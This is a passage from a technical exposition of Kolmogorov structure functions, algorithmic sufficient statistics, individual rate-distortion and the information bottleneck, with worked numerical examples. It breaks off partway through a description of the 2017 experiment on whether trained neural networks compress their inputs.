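h_x(α) = min log₂|A| over all sets A with x ∈ A and K(A) ≤ α.

K(A) is the length of the shortest program that prints all of A's members and then stops. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) point out in *Algorithmic statistics* that if the program did not have to stop, every string would have a simple model, the set of all strings no more complex than itself.

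A model and a serial number together form a two-part code for x: first a program for A, then the position of x in the list. No code can be shorter than the shortest program, so, up to a constant,

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log₂|A|.

The graph of h_x therefore never drops below the line K(x) − α. It also falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of model, because one can cut the list into 2^s equal parts and use s more bits to specify the part that contains x, which shortens the serial number by s bits.

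A is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if the two-part code is about as short as possible, so that K(A) + log₂|A| ≈ K(x). The simplest such set is called the minimal sufficient statistic. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret its description as containing all the meaningful information in x, and the serial number as noise.

The randomness deficiency of x in A measures how untypical a member x is:

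δ(x|A) = log₂|A| − K(x|A),

where K(x|A) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the list. Fewer than one member in 2^β has a deficiency greater than β. A large deficiency means that x has some simple property that few other members share. If 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up tails, the set of all strings of that length contains the result, but the deficiency is nearly 100,000 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi conclude that a good method should reject the fair coin as an explanation here, even though it is the true cause.

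Every sufficient statistic has a deficiency close to zero, but a model with a deficiency close to zero may not be a sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Shen take an incompressible n-bit string x and remove one unrelated string y from the set of all n-bit strings. The string x is still a typical member of the set, but describing the set now takes about n bits, all of them about y. The deficiency shows whether a model misses structure in x, while the total code length also shows whether the model contains irrelevant information.

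### Three strings of a million bits

The table gives approximate figures for three kinds of typical strings and excludes the fixed length of the program text. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits.

| String | K(x) | Minimal sufficient statistic | Bits to describe the set | Bits to find x in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101…01 | 20 | x alone | 20 | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1,000,000 | all strings of this length | 20 | 1,000,000 |
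| Tosses with 11% heads | 500,000 | all strings with this number of heads | 40 | 500,000 |

For the repetitive string, h_x drops to zero almost at once. For the fair coin, it starts at a million bits and then falls by one bit for each extra bit of model, because a longer model can only copy out individual tosses. Including the first hundred tosses in the model shortens the serial number by a hundred bits but lengthens the model by as much, which is an exact form of overfitting. In a short abstract, his only written account of the proposal, Kolmogorov reserved the term "probabilistically random" for strings whose curve soon settles into this one-for-one decline.

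For the biased coin, the set of all strings is a bad model, with a deficiency of half a million bits. Another 20 bits are enough to state the number of heads, which shortens the serial number by 500,000 bits. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the serial number by only one bit. The minimal sufficient statistic is the number of heads, as in Fisher's theory, but here there is no parameter θ and no assumption that the tosses were independent.

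The structure function also describes how well x can be predicted. Suppose a predictor gives a probability for each bit of x after seeing the earlier ones, and loses −log₂ p bits when it gave the actual bit probability p. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that the smallest total loss of any predictor with complexity α is h_x(α), up to logarithmic terms. To turn a set A into a predictor, one takes the members that agree with x so far and uses the share that continue with a 1 as the probability of a 1. The probabilities of the actual bits multiply to 1/|A|, so the total loss is log₂|A|. Conversely, a predictor can lose m bits or less on at most 2^m strings, and these strings form a set that serves as a model. So h_x describes the trade-off between a predictor's complexity and its accuracy. However, one chooses the best predictor knowing all of x, so a small loss does not guarantee good predictions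 of later data.

### Other distortion measures

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, extended the idea to other kinds of error. For a reproduction y with distortion d(x,y), the rate-distortion function of the single string x is

r_x(δ) = min K(y) over all y with d(x,y) ≤ δ.

The ball of strings within distortion δ of y corresponds to the set A. If the reproduction is a set containing x, and its distortion is the logarithm of its size, then r_x is the structure function with its axes swapped. If the distortion is the fraction of wrong bits, a typical string of n fair-coin tosses has r_x(δ) ≈ n(1 − H(δ)), which is n times Shannon's formula.

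Other strings have very different curves. The curve for a string x shows the complexity of the simplest ball that contains x against the logarithm of the ball's size. It starts at K(x), never falls by more than one bit per unit of log size, and ends near zero when the ball contains all n-bit strings. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that every curve of this kind approximately belongs to some string, provided that the family of balls has a short description and that small balls can cover a large one without much waste. Any simply described curve matches some string's structure function to within logarithmic terms. For distortion measures in general, they proved only a looser bound proportional to √(n log n), which is still small compared with n.

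Vereshchagin and Shen give a clear proof for the structure function. They choose a target curve t that falls by at least one bit at each step. For each complexity i, they cross out every n-bit string that belongs to a set with complexity at most i and at most 2^(t(i)) members. There are about 2^i such sets, so each i eliminates at most about 2^(i+t(i)) strings, which is never more than 2^n. With a small adjustment to the sizes, some string survives. They take x to be the first surviving string, so no model of x lies below the target curve.

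To find a model on the curve, we keep a block of the first 2^(t(i)) strings not yet crossed out as the crossing-out proceeds. Whenever every string in the block has been crossed out, we replace the block with the next one. This happens only about 2^i times, so i bits are enough to specify the last block, which contains x.

Sudden drops are possible because an extra bit of model must save at least one bit of serial number, with no upper limit on the saving. Shannon's curve cannot have such drops because it is convex. It is convex because codes can be mixed, but mixing may not help with a single string, since half of a good reproduction can take as many bits to describe as the whole.

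In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example, the share of wrong bits falls from 1/3 to 1/6 at a rate of n(1 − H(1/3)) bits, or about 82,000 for a string of a million bits. One way to produce such a string is to encode a random 82,000-bit message as a million bits with a suitable error-correcting code, then flip one bit in six at random. A description shorter than the message cannot identify the codeword, and does no better than it would for coin tosses. Once the description is long enough to hold the message, the errors fall by half. This sudden drop resembles the phase transitions that researchers report in the training of neural networks.

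Another of their theorems concerns the quality of the models on the curve. Among models with complexity at most α, the smallest set that contains x is also one in which x is as typical as possible, up to logarithmic terms. The lowest achievable deficiency is

h_x(α) + α − K(x),

the height of the graph above the line K(x) − α. The same holds for other distortion measures, so the least distorted description at a given rate is also the best fitting. The result is certain for every string, where classical statistics usually offers only high probability. It is also useful because no algorithm can approximate the lowest deficiency directly, whereas a search for small sets at least makes steady progress.

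If a source's probabilities have a short description, averaging r_x over its outputs gives approximately Shannon's curve. One half of this result holds for all such sources. The other half requires the typical outputs to be about equally likely, as they are for independent draws and for many sources with stable long-run statistics. With independent draws, nearly every string has a curve close to Shannon's, so strings whose curves drop suddenly are extremely rare. But a source that transmits coded messages over a noisy line would produce such strings routinely.

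### Denoising with real compressors

The best-fit theorem suggests a way to remove noise. If a noisy picture x differs from a clean one in a fraction δ of its pixels, chosen at random, then the simplest picture y within distortion δ of x is a good candidate for the original. De Rooij and Vitányi tested this by replacing K(y) with the size of y under their own compressor, which is similar to the common program bzip2. Apart from a constant, compressed size is never smaller than Kolmogorov complexity, but it may be much larger. For example, such a compressor cannot shorten the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

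They then had to find the reproductions that no other candidate beats on both size and distortion. Checking every candidate was feasible only for objects that compress to about 25 bits, and a search that accepted only improvements soon got stuck. So they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, splices pieces of them together, changes them at random, and tends to discard those that others beat on both counts. Runs took days or weeks on a desktop computer.

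The clearest success was a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 pixels square, with 377 of its 4,096 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The reproduction with the shortest two-part code took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in three pixels. A simple rule that inverts a pixel if at least five of its eight neighbours have the other colour left 40 wrong pixels, nearly all along the edges.

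The other results were more modest. De Rooij and Vitányi made 68 random errors in a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and gave the compressor the rest of the first two chapters as background. The program corrected 26 errors and added 4, which left 46 in the chosen version. It turned "JeaFned" into "yearned" instead of "learned". For a noisy grey picture of a mouse, choosing the shortest code gave a version that was simpler than the best one in the pool and lost some of the shading.

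In theory, the length of the two-part code should stay constant once the model is more complex than the minimal sufficient statistic, but in these experiments it tended to rise. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor, which used 2,736 bits to encode the noise in the cross when a serial number would have taken 1,810. Their stopping rule also limits what can be concluded from the tests. They let each denoising run continue at least until the pool contained something as good as the clean original on both size and distortion, which a user who has only the noisy picture cannot check.

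### Uncomputability and minimum description length

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one existed, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That string would have a complexity of only a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. One can still estimate K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

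Vereshchagin and Vitányi reply that searching for the shortest two-part code has the same weakness but is still worthwhile. The current best model changes only a finite number of times, and its code length is always an upper bound on its deficiency plus K(x). However, the search may take longer than anyone can wait.

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle of 1978 keeps the two-part code and gives up the ambition of covering every possible model. The user chooses a class of models and a code for naming them, and then selects the model H that minimises

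L(H) − log₂ P(x|H),

where L(H) is the length of the model's name. Suppose that the class contains a fair coin, which costs nothing to name, and 32 evenly spaced biases, which cost five bits each. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin needs 1,000 bits and the nearest bias needs 971 + 5 = 976, so the data justify the extra parameter. For 520 heads, the nearest bias needs 999 + 5 = 1,004 bits, and the fair coin wins.

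Everything here is computable, but the method can detect only structure that the chosen class can express. For example, a string of 500 repetitions of "01" also takes 1,000 bits to describe in this class. The theorems about Kolmogorov complexity do not automatically carry over to restricted classes. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world", meant to guide work on practical classes. Vereshchagin and Shen acknowledge a big gap between their theory and machine learning.

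### Strings without a simple model

Some strings have no simple model that fits. Kolmogorov called x (α,β)-stochastic if it belongs to a set with complexity at most α in which its deficiency is at most β. Vereshchagin and Shen show that whenever α + β falls short of n by more than a fixed multiple of log n, some n-bit strings are not (α,β)-stochastic. They call the most extreme cases antistochastic. The only useful models for such a string are the set of all n-bit strings and the set containing only the string itself. If an antistochastic string has a million bits and a complexity of 500,000, any half of its bits, plus a few bits of advice, determines the other half.

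The minimal sufficient statistic of an antistochastic string is the string itself, so all of its information counts as structure. This would be a serious problem if ordinary data were like that, but Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that any program with access to random bits has a probability of at most about 2^(−α) of producing an n-bit string that is not (α,α)-stochastic. Leonid Levin's explanation is that non-stochastic strings contain a great deal of information about the halting problem, the problem of determining which programs eventually stop. No algorithm can solve it, and a random process is very unlikely to produce the answers by chance.

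A long minimal sufficient statistic may therefore contain something quite different from the regularities a scientist hopes to find. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, proved that such a statistic can be used to solve the halting problem for all programs up to a certain length, which depends on the amount of computation behind x. He also found strings for which the statistic contains substantial other information.

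### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that, if standard conjectures hold, no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million bits of its output have a short program, the generator plus the seed, so h_x falls to zero almost as quickly as for the repetitive string. But a learner with limited computing time and no seed can't compress the output at all, so the structure function doesn't describe the trade-off that learner faces.

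Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, has the same defect. In its simplest form, it is the complexity of the simplest set in which x is a typical member, which is roughly the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that many complicated objects become simple when computing time is unlimited. For example, an exact simulation could reproduce the swirls of two mixing fluids from suitable starting data. It is also impossible to prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated, because Chaitin showed that no formal system can prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

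Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, is the running time of the fastest program for x whose length is close to the shortest possible. Repetitive strings and coin tosses are both shallow, while the result of a long calculation that has no shortcut is deep. Pseudorandom output is also shallow because its generator runs quickly, so depth does not measure how hard it is to find the seed.

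Finzi and colleagues impose the time limit on the model itself. They consider programs P that can both generate data and calculate probabilities within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of X, meaning the structure that an observer with T steps can extract. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, which is what looks random to that observer. They prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, as it should.

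Epiplexity has its own limitations. X is again a random quantity, usually a whole data set, so epiplexity does not describe a single string as Kolmogorov intended. Finzi and colleagues can prove only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows like log n, which they concede is a very modest amount of structure. In practice they estimate it from neural network training, for instance as the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, but the heuristic argument for this estimate does not cleanly separate structure from noise. Epiplexity also counts every regularity the observer can extract, whether or not it is useful for a later task.

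## The information bottleneck, from 1999

Tishby and colleagues used a second variable to decide which regularities in the data are worth keeping. Nobody can list the features of a sound wave that the ear and brain use to recognise words, but an engineer often has recordings with transcripts or the speakers' names. A good summary of the recordings keeps the words and drops the voice if the second variable is the transcript, and does the reverse if it is the speaker's name.

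Let X be the data, Y the target and T the summary. A noisy mapping p(t|x) produces T from X alone, so Y → X → T is a Markov chain. The information bottleneck is the mapping that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

In this section, complexity means I(X;T), the number of bits the summary keeps about its input, and accuracy means I(T;Y). The multiplier β is the most bits about the data that one would accept in exchange for one bit about the target. By the data-processing inequality, I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T), so an empty summary is optimal for every β up to 1. Higher values of β give more detailed summaries. Plotting the greatest possible I(T;Y) against I(X;T) gives the bottleneck curve, whose slope at the point selected by β is 1/β.

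Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) stress in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* that T is not a hidden cause. Many statistical models assume that some unseen variable produces both X and Y and makes them independent of each other. The bottleneck needs only the joint distribution of X and Y, and makes no assumption about how the data arose.

### How KL divergence becomes the distortion

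The information about Y that a summary loses is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y). Writing out both terms, p(y) cancels and leaves the average of log₂[p(y|x)/p(y|t)]. For someone who knows both x and t, the target still has the distribution p(y|x), because t adds nothing to x. The loss is therefore an average KL divergence:

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = E[D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))].

The mapping has no effect on I(X;Y), so minimising the bottleneck objective is the same as minimising

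I(X;T) + β E[D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))].

This has the form of Shannon's problem. The distortion between x and t is the divergence from the prediction based on the full data, x, to the prediction based on the summary, t.

An early application was clustering words. Suppose that 90 per cent of the articles containing "striker" are about sport and the rest are about politics. Replacing the word with a cluster whose articles are 80 per cent about sport gives a distortion of 0.05 bits, while using a cluster whose articles are 20 per cent about sport gives 1.65 bits. The distortion does not depend on the words' spelling or dictionary meanings.

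For fixed predictions p(y|t), the exponential formula of rate-distortion theory gives the best mapping. A change in the mapping also changes the predictions, but to first order this has no effect on the objective, because p(y|t) is already the prediction with the smallest average divergence. At the optimum, three equations hold together:

1. p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))] / Z(x)
2. p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)
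3. p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t)

Both sums run over x, and the divergence in the exponent is in natural units. As Tishby and colleagues emphasise, they did not assume the divergence; it "emerged" from the optimisation. It does, however, follow from their assumption that mutual information is the right measure of accuracy.

The assumption amounts to a particular way of scoring predictions. Suppose the receiver answers with a probability distribution q over the possible targets and loses log₂ 1/q(y) when the target turns out to be y. The expected loss for someone who has seen x is

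H(Y|X=x) + D(p(y|x)‖q).

No code can reduce the first part, just as no code could reduce the variance of Y given X under squared error. The best prediction from a message t is p(y|t), which has an average loss of H(Y|T), so keeping the loss at or below D requires the message to carry at least H(Y) − D bits about the target. The bottleneck is therefore Dobrushin and Tsybakov's indirect rate-distortion problem under log loss, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the practical version, in which a trained classifier supplies the predictions p(y|t).

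Log loss depends only on the probability the receiver gave to the right answer. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign counts the same as mistaking one breed of dog for another, if the right answer was given the same probability in both cases. An engineer who considers some mistakes worse than others still has to choose a distortion measure.

### Where the iteration can get stuck

Tishby and colleagues turned the three equations into an algorithm that updates the mapping, the codeword frequencies p(t) and the predictions p(y|t) in turn. No update can increase the objective, I(X;T) + βE[D], which is never negative, so its value converges, though not necessarily to the minimum.

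The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm keeps the list of reproductions and their distortions fixed. The function it minimises is jointly convex in the mapping and the output frequencies, so every local minimum is global. The third update of the bottleneck algorithm moves the codewords, which changes the distortions. The function this algorithm minimises is convex in each of its three arguments separately, but not jointly in all three.

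For example, let Y be a pair of fair coin tosses that a sender hears over two bad telephone lines, the first wrong one time in ten and the second one time in five. The sender may use two codewords. Grouping the four possible messages by the first toss keeps 0.53 bits of information about Y, and grouping them by the second keeps 0.28 bits. Either grouping uses 1 bit. If the algorithm starts with the second grouping and β is large, it stays there, because each message has a divergence of 0.53 bits from its own codeword and 1.73 bits from the other. Moving any single message would not help, although regrouping them by the first toss would nearly double the accuracy.

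Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the problem becomes convex if one treats each item as a distribution p(y|x) and allows every possible distribution as a codeword, because all the distortions are then fixed in advance. This doesn't give a practical algorithm, since the list of codewords is infinite even for a target with two values. Users instead try several starting points or begin with a low β and raise it slowly. At low β all codewords give the same prediction, and at certain critical values of β they split into groups with different predictions.

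### Coarser summaries of nine tosses

As β grows without limit, the bottleneck curve ends at the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that keeps all the information about the target. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the rest of the curve as relaxing Fisher's criterion by allowing the summary to lose some information and the mapping to be random.

In the example of nine tosses with a uniform prior, X is the sequence and Y is the coin's bias. The count of heads keeps 1.17 bits of information about the bias, and summaries that use fewer bits than the count keep less.

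| Summary of the nine tosses | Bits about the tosses | Bits about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| One toss picked at random | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Which side won | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0–3, 4–5 or 6–9 heads | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 0–2, 3–6 or 7–9 heads | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Number of heads | 3.32 | 1.17 |
| Whole sequence | 7.66 | 1.17 |

Recording only which side won keeps just over half of the information about the bias and takes less than a third as many bits as recording the full count. Returns diminish as the summary gets more detailed. Moving from the winner to the better three-way split adds 0.45 bits about the bias for each extra bit of summary, and moving from there to the full count adds 0.18.

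The two three-way splits use nearly the same number of bits per coin, but the one with the wide middle group keeps more information about the bias. Chance variation in the count is greatest for a fair coin, so counts near the middle are weak evidence of which of several similar biases produced them, and merging them loses little. The other split lies below the bottleneck curve. A sender with many coins could use the wide-middle split for 91 per cent of them and report only the winner for the rest. This would use the same 1.52 bits per coin as the other split and keep 0.84 bits instead of 0.80.

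In the bottleneck method, the best choice among the empty summary, the winner, the better three-way split and the count depends on β, the value placed on each bit about the bias. The empty summary is best up to β = 1.64, the winner from there to 2.24, the three-way split up to about 5.7, and the count beyond that. Under Fisher's theory, only the count or something more detailed is acceptable, however many bits that takes.

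### Replacing the input with a statistic

All the summaries in the table except the whole sequence depend on the tosses only through the number of heads. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves that no other kind of summary does better. If a statistic Z of the input X is sufficient for the target, replacing X with Z leaves the whole bottleneck curve unchanged. Peter Harremoës and Tishby observed this for finite sets in 2007 but only briefly sketched a proof.

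Armstrong's proof takes any mapping p(t|x) and averages it over all the inputs that share a value of Z. The average mapping keeps exactly as much information about Y, since those inputs all support the same prediction. Its rate is lower by exactly

I(X;T) − I(Z;T) = I(X;T|Z),

the information that the summary held about differences between inputs with the same Z.

Suppose a sender reports the first of the nine tosses. This takes 1 bit and gives 0.28 bits about the bias. Averaging this mapping over all the sequences with k heads gives one that reports "heads" with probability k/9, as if the sender picked a toss at random and didn't say which. The receiver still learns 0.28 bits about the bias, but only 0.36 bits about the sequence, because the report no longer includes 0.64 bits about the order of the tosses. A random mapping can therefore require fewer bits than a deterministic one that is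 equally informative about the bias, although the sender has to encode many sets of tosses together to achieve the lower rate.

The theorem can also save computing time. An algorithm for the nine tosses needs a table with 10 rows instead of 512, and the reduction could be much greater for an image or a sound recording. Under log loss, the equivalence holds for blocks of any length, not only in the limit of long ones. However, the user must already know a sufficient statistic, and a statistic that is sufficient for one target may not be sufficient for another. Armstrong makes no claim about statistics that are only approximately sufficient.

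### A trade-off between two rates

Mutual information is convenient, but I(T;Y) does not obviously measure anything a user would care about. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2003), in *An Information Theoretic Tradeoff Between Complexity and Accuracy*, showed that the bottleneck solves a known coding problem. They also related it to source coding with side information, which Rudolf Ahlswede and János Körner had studied in 1975.

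In that problem, one sender must describe Y exactly, and a helper who sees only X may also send a message. Without the helper, the sender needs H(Y) bits per item. If the helper uses I(X;T) bits per item, the sender needs only H(Y|T), a reduction of I(T;Y). Both axes of the bottleneck curve are therefore rates that one could measure on a communication line. For instance, if Y is a fair coin toss and the helper learns the result over a line that reports it wrongly one time in ten, half a bit from the helper reduces what the sender needs by 0.30 bits.

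The optimisation is older than its use in learning. Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner stated an equivalent problem in 1975, as a step in a proof about the information two variables have in common.

Shamir and colleagues give another reason to judge a summary by I(T;Y). In document classification, X can be a word, Y its document's topic, and T a cluster of words. A program classifies a document by comparing the frequencies of the clusters in it with their usual frequencies in each topic. The probability of confusing two topics falls exponentially with the length of the document, at a rate set by the divergence between the two topics' cluster frequencies. Clusters with a high I(T;Y) keep these divergences large on average. The argument is weaker when a program must classify each item from a single observation.

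### Gaussian data, one direction at a time

When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the curve has an exact formula. The solution depends on the directions in the space of X that canonical correlation analysis finds. Each direction has a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of its variance that Y leaves unexplained. A direction with λ = 0.1 is closely tied to Y, and one with λ = 1 is unrelated to it.

The best summary is a linear function of X plus Gaussian noise. A direction enters the summary when β reaches 1/(1−λ), and from then on contributes

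½ log₂[(β−1)(1−λ)/λ] bits to I(X;T).

Its contribution to I(T;Y) is smaller by ½ log₂[β(1−λ)]. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot an example with four directions, with λ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the totals at the four values of β where a new direction is about to enter.

| β | Direction about to enter | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | λ = 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
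| 3.33 | λ = 0.7 | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| 10 | λ = 0.9 | 5.73 | 2.19 |

X contains 2.49 bits about Y in total, and the first direction alone can supply nearly half of that at a rate of 1.58 bits. Directions enter one at a time, as components do in reverse water-filling, but the bottleneck ranks them by how closely they are tied to the target rather than by their variance. Multiplying one measurement by a thousand would therefore make it enter first in water-filling but have no effect on the bottleneck.

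The curve is smooth even though the number of directions in use changes in whole steps, because each direction contributes zero when it enters. Using only one direction causes no loss until β reaches 2, after which the loss grows with β.

### Predicting the future from the past

The natural target for a sequence of observations is its own future. In *Structure or Noise?*, Still and Crutchfield (2007) took X to be the past of a process and Y its future, and showed that the exact end of the curve is an object physicists had already defined for other reasons.

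Computational mechanics is a theory of how processes store and use information. According to Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, it grew out of attempts to reconstruct the dynamics of turbulent fluids from a few measured signals. The theory groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and calls these groups causal states. "Causal" here refers to prediction and does not mean that anyone has intervened in the process to test a cause. The causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, and their entropy is the statistical complexity of the process.

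Suppose a machine prints 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, except that it always prints 0 after a 1. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. The last symbol is a 1 a third of the time, so the statistical complexity is 0.92 bits. The past contains only 0.25 bits of information about the future, so an optimal predictor has to store more information than it can predict, as with the count of heads.

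As β increases without limit, equation 1 assigns each past to the codeword whose prediction has the smallest divergence from that past's own prediction. The divergence is zero only if the predictions match, so pasts with the same predictions form groups, which are the causal states. Lower values of β merge states with similar predictions. Still and Crutchfield calculated the curve for a process with infinitely many causal states, using pasts of five symbols and futures of two, for which six states are enough.

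| States | Bits about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |

They recommend three states as a compromise because the curve bends sharply near that point. The bend depends on the process, and some processes have none. Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict future ones, so the coin's curve is a single point at zero. For a signal that repeats every four steps, two bits of memory identify the position in the cycle, and each bit or fraction of a bit stored provides an equal amount of information about the future. The curve is therefore a straight line, and no stopping point on it is better than another.

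These calculations start from a known process. Finding causal states from data is much harder. Crutchfield and colleagues mostly defend the approach against a rival one, but they admit that, in their experience, general frameworks run into serious trouble when applied to experiments.

### Estimating the curve from a sample

Tishby and colleagues also assumed that the joint distribution was known, and set aside the problem of estimating it. In practice, users count how often each pair of values occurs in a sample and put those frequencies into the equations. With 10,000 words and 20 topics, the table of pairs has 200,000 entries, most of which may be empty.

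Shamir and colleagues proved that the information in a summary can be much easier to estimate than the table. For a mapping chosen in advance, the error in I(T;Y) is at most about

(3|T| + 2) ln m · √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) nats,

with probability 1 − δ, where m is the sample size and |T| the number of values that the summary can take. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) A further term, proportional to |Y||T|/m, is usually negligible. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear at all, so a summary with few values needs few examples even if X has millions of values.

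The bound is loose. For a summary with three possible values, a target with ten and 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 examples guarantee only that the error is below 2.2 bits. That is useless because such a summary holds at most 1.58 bits. A million examples lower the bound to a third of a bit. The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for estimating its size.

A learner normally uses the same sample to choose the mapping, which requires a different bound. Shamir and colleagues derived one that depends on how much p(t|x) varies from one input to another. It falls to zero when the summary does not depend on the input, so more compression gives a tighter guarantee. Their simplified version contains the square root of |T||X|, so it again depends on the number of possible inputs. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), which applied these results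 to deep networks, describes the bounds as independent of the number of inputs. That is correct for a mapping chosen in advance, but not for the simplified bound for a learned mapping.

Both results concern errors in estimating information, not mistakes on new examples. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) argues that much of the later literature assumed that a low I(X;T) helps a learner to generalise, although nobody had proved a valid bound on the number of examples required. Its own bound requires both the summary and the function that computes it to be simple.

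### Targets that are a function of the input

In many classification problems each input has one correct label, so that Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the bottleneck then behaves quite differently. A summary can report the label and nothing else, so every bit it keeps can be a bit about the target. The best accuracy at a rate of r bits is

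I(T;Y) = r for r up to H(Y), and H(Y) beyond that.

The curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, followed by a flat line, like the curve for the repeating signal. Varying β selects points by their slope. For β below 1, the optimum is an empty summary, and for any finite β above 1, it is the label itself. At β = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) states these cases as a theorem. Adjusting β therefore won't produce a summary of intermediate detail, except by chance at β = 1.

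This defect comes from the Lagrangian rather than the curve, and Kolchinsky and colleagues fixed it by squaring the rate term. On the rising line, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both equal r, so minimising I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y) means minimising r² − βr, which gives r = β/2. Each β now selects a different point until r reaches H(Y).

Their second objection concerns the curve itself. Consider a summary that reports the correct label with probability α and otherwise outputs a blank. It keeps αH(Y) bits about the input and the same number about the label, so it is optimal for every α, although it shows nothing about how the labels are related. With photographs of dogs and kitchenware, a summary that merges collies with retrievers scores no better under the bottleneck than one at the same rate that merges collies with teapots or leaves some photographs blank, although one might have expected a lower-rate summary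 to merge the two breeds of dog first.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a neural network that encoded each image in two noisy units. The ordinary objective gave only three kinds of optimal result: no compression, ten tight clusters (one for each digit), or a single cluster. The collapse to a single cluster occurred when β was about 2.2 rather than 1, which they attribute to practical details of the training. When the compression term was squared, stronger compression reduced the ten clusters to six, three and finally one. In one run, the three clusters contained the digit 1, the digit 7 and all the other digits together. Other runs with the same setting produced different groups, so the groupings were arbitrary even though the network had found points close to the curve.

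The effect does not require the target to be an exact function of the input. If the target deviates from such a function with a small probability ε, all the optimal summaries lie within a distance proportional to −ε log ε of the corner where T is the label. At the other extreme, Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a result of Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues that the curve bends throughout if every value of Y is possible for every x. The bad telephone line meets this condition, and so might a set of photographs whose labels people disagree about. The disagreements contain information, missing from a single correct label, about which categories resemble each other.

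If no input occurs twice in a training set, each input has exactly one recorded label, so Y is a function of X within the sample even when the underlying problem is noisy. A network that classifies the whole training set correctly must then keep all H(Y) bits of information about the labels in every layer, though its layers can differ in how much they compress the input.

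## Whether trained networks compress their inputs, from 2015

Each layer of a deep neural network is computed from the layer before. The label Y, the input X and the hidden layers T₁, T₂, … therefore form a Markov chain, Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → …, and by the data-processing inequality no layer holds more information about the input or the label than the layer before it. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed treating each layer as a summary in the sense of the information bottleneck. Each layer is then a point on a graph called the information plane. The horizontal axis is complexity, which again means I(X;T), the number of bits a hidden layer keeps about the network's input, and the vertical axis is I(T;Y). Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network should lie close to the bottleneck curve.

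Ordinary training lowers the log loss on the training labels. This loss rewards only information about the labels and does not penalize I(X;T). If hidden layers still discard irrelevant details of the input, the cause must be the training procedure or the architecture, and such compression might help explain why large networks predict well on new data.

### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression in networks small enough to list every possible input. Each input had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spaced evenly on a sphere, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. Each pattern was labelled 0 or 1 by a rule that gave the same answer however the sphere was rotated. The patterns fall into 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another. For rules of this kind the group is the minimal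 sufficient statistic, so a network could discard everything else about the pattern without losing information about the label. The labels were very slightly random, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits.

The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small random batches of examples. There was no explicit penalty for complexity. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on a different random sample of the patterns, usually 85 per cent of them.

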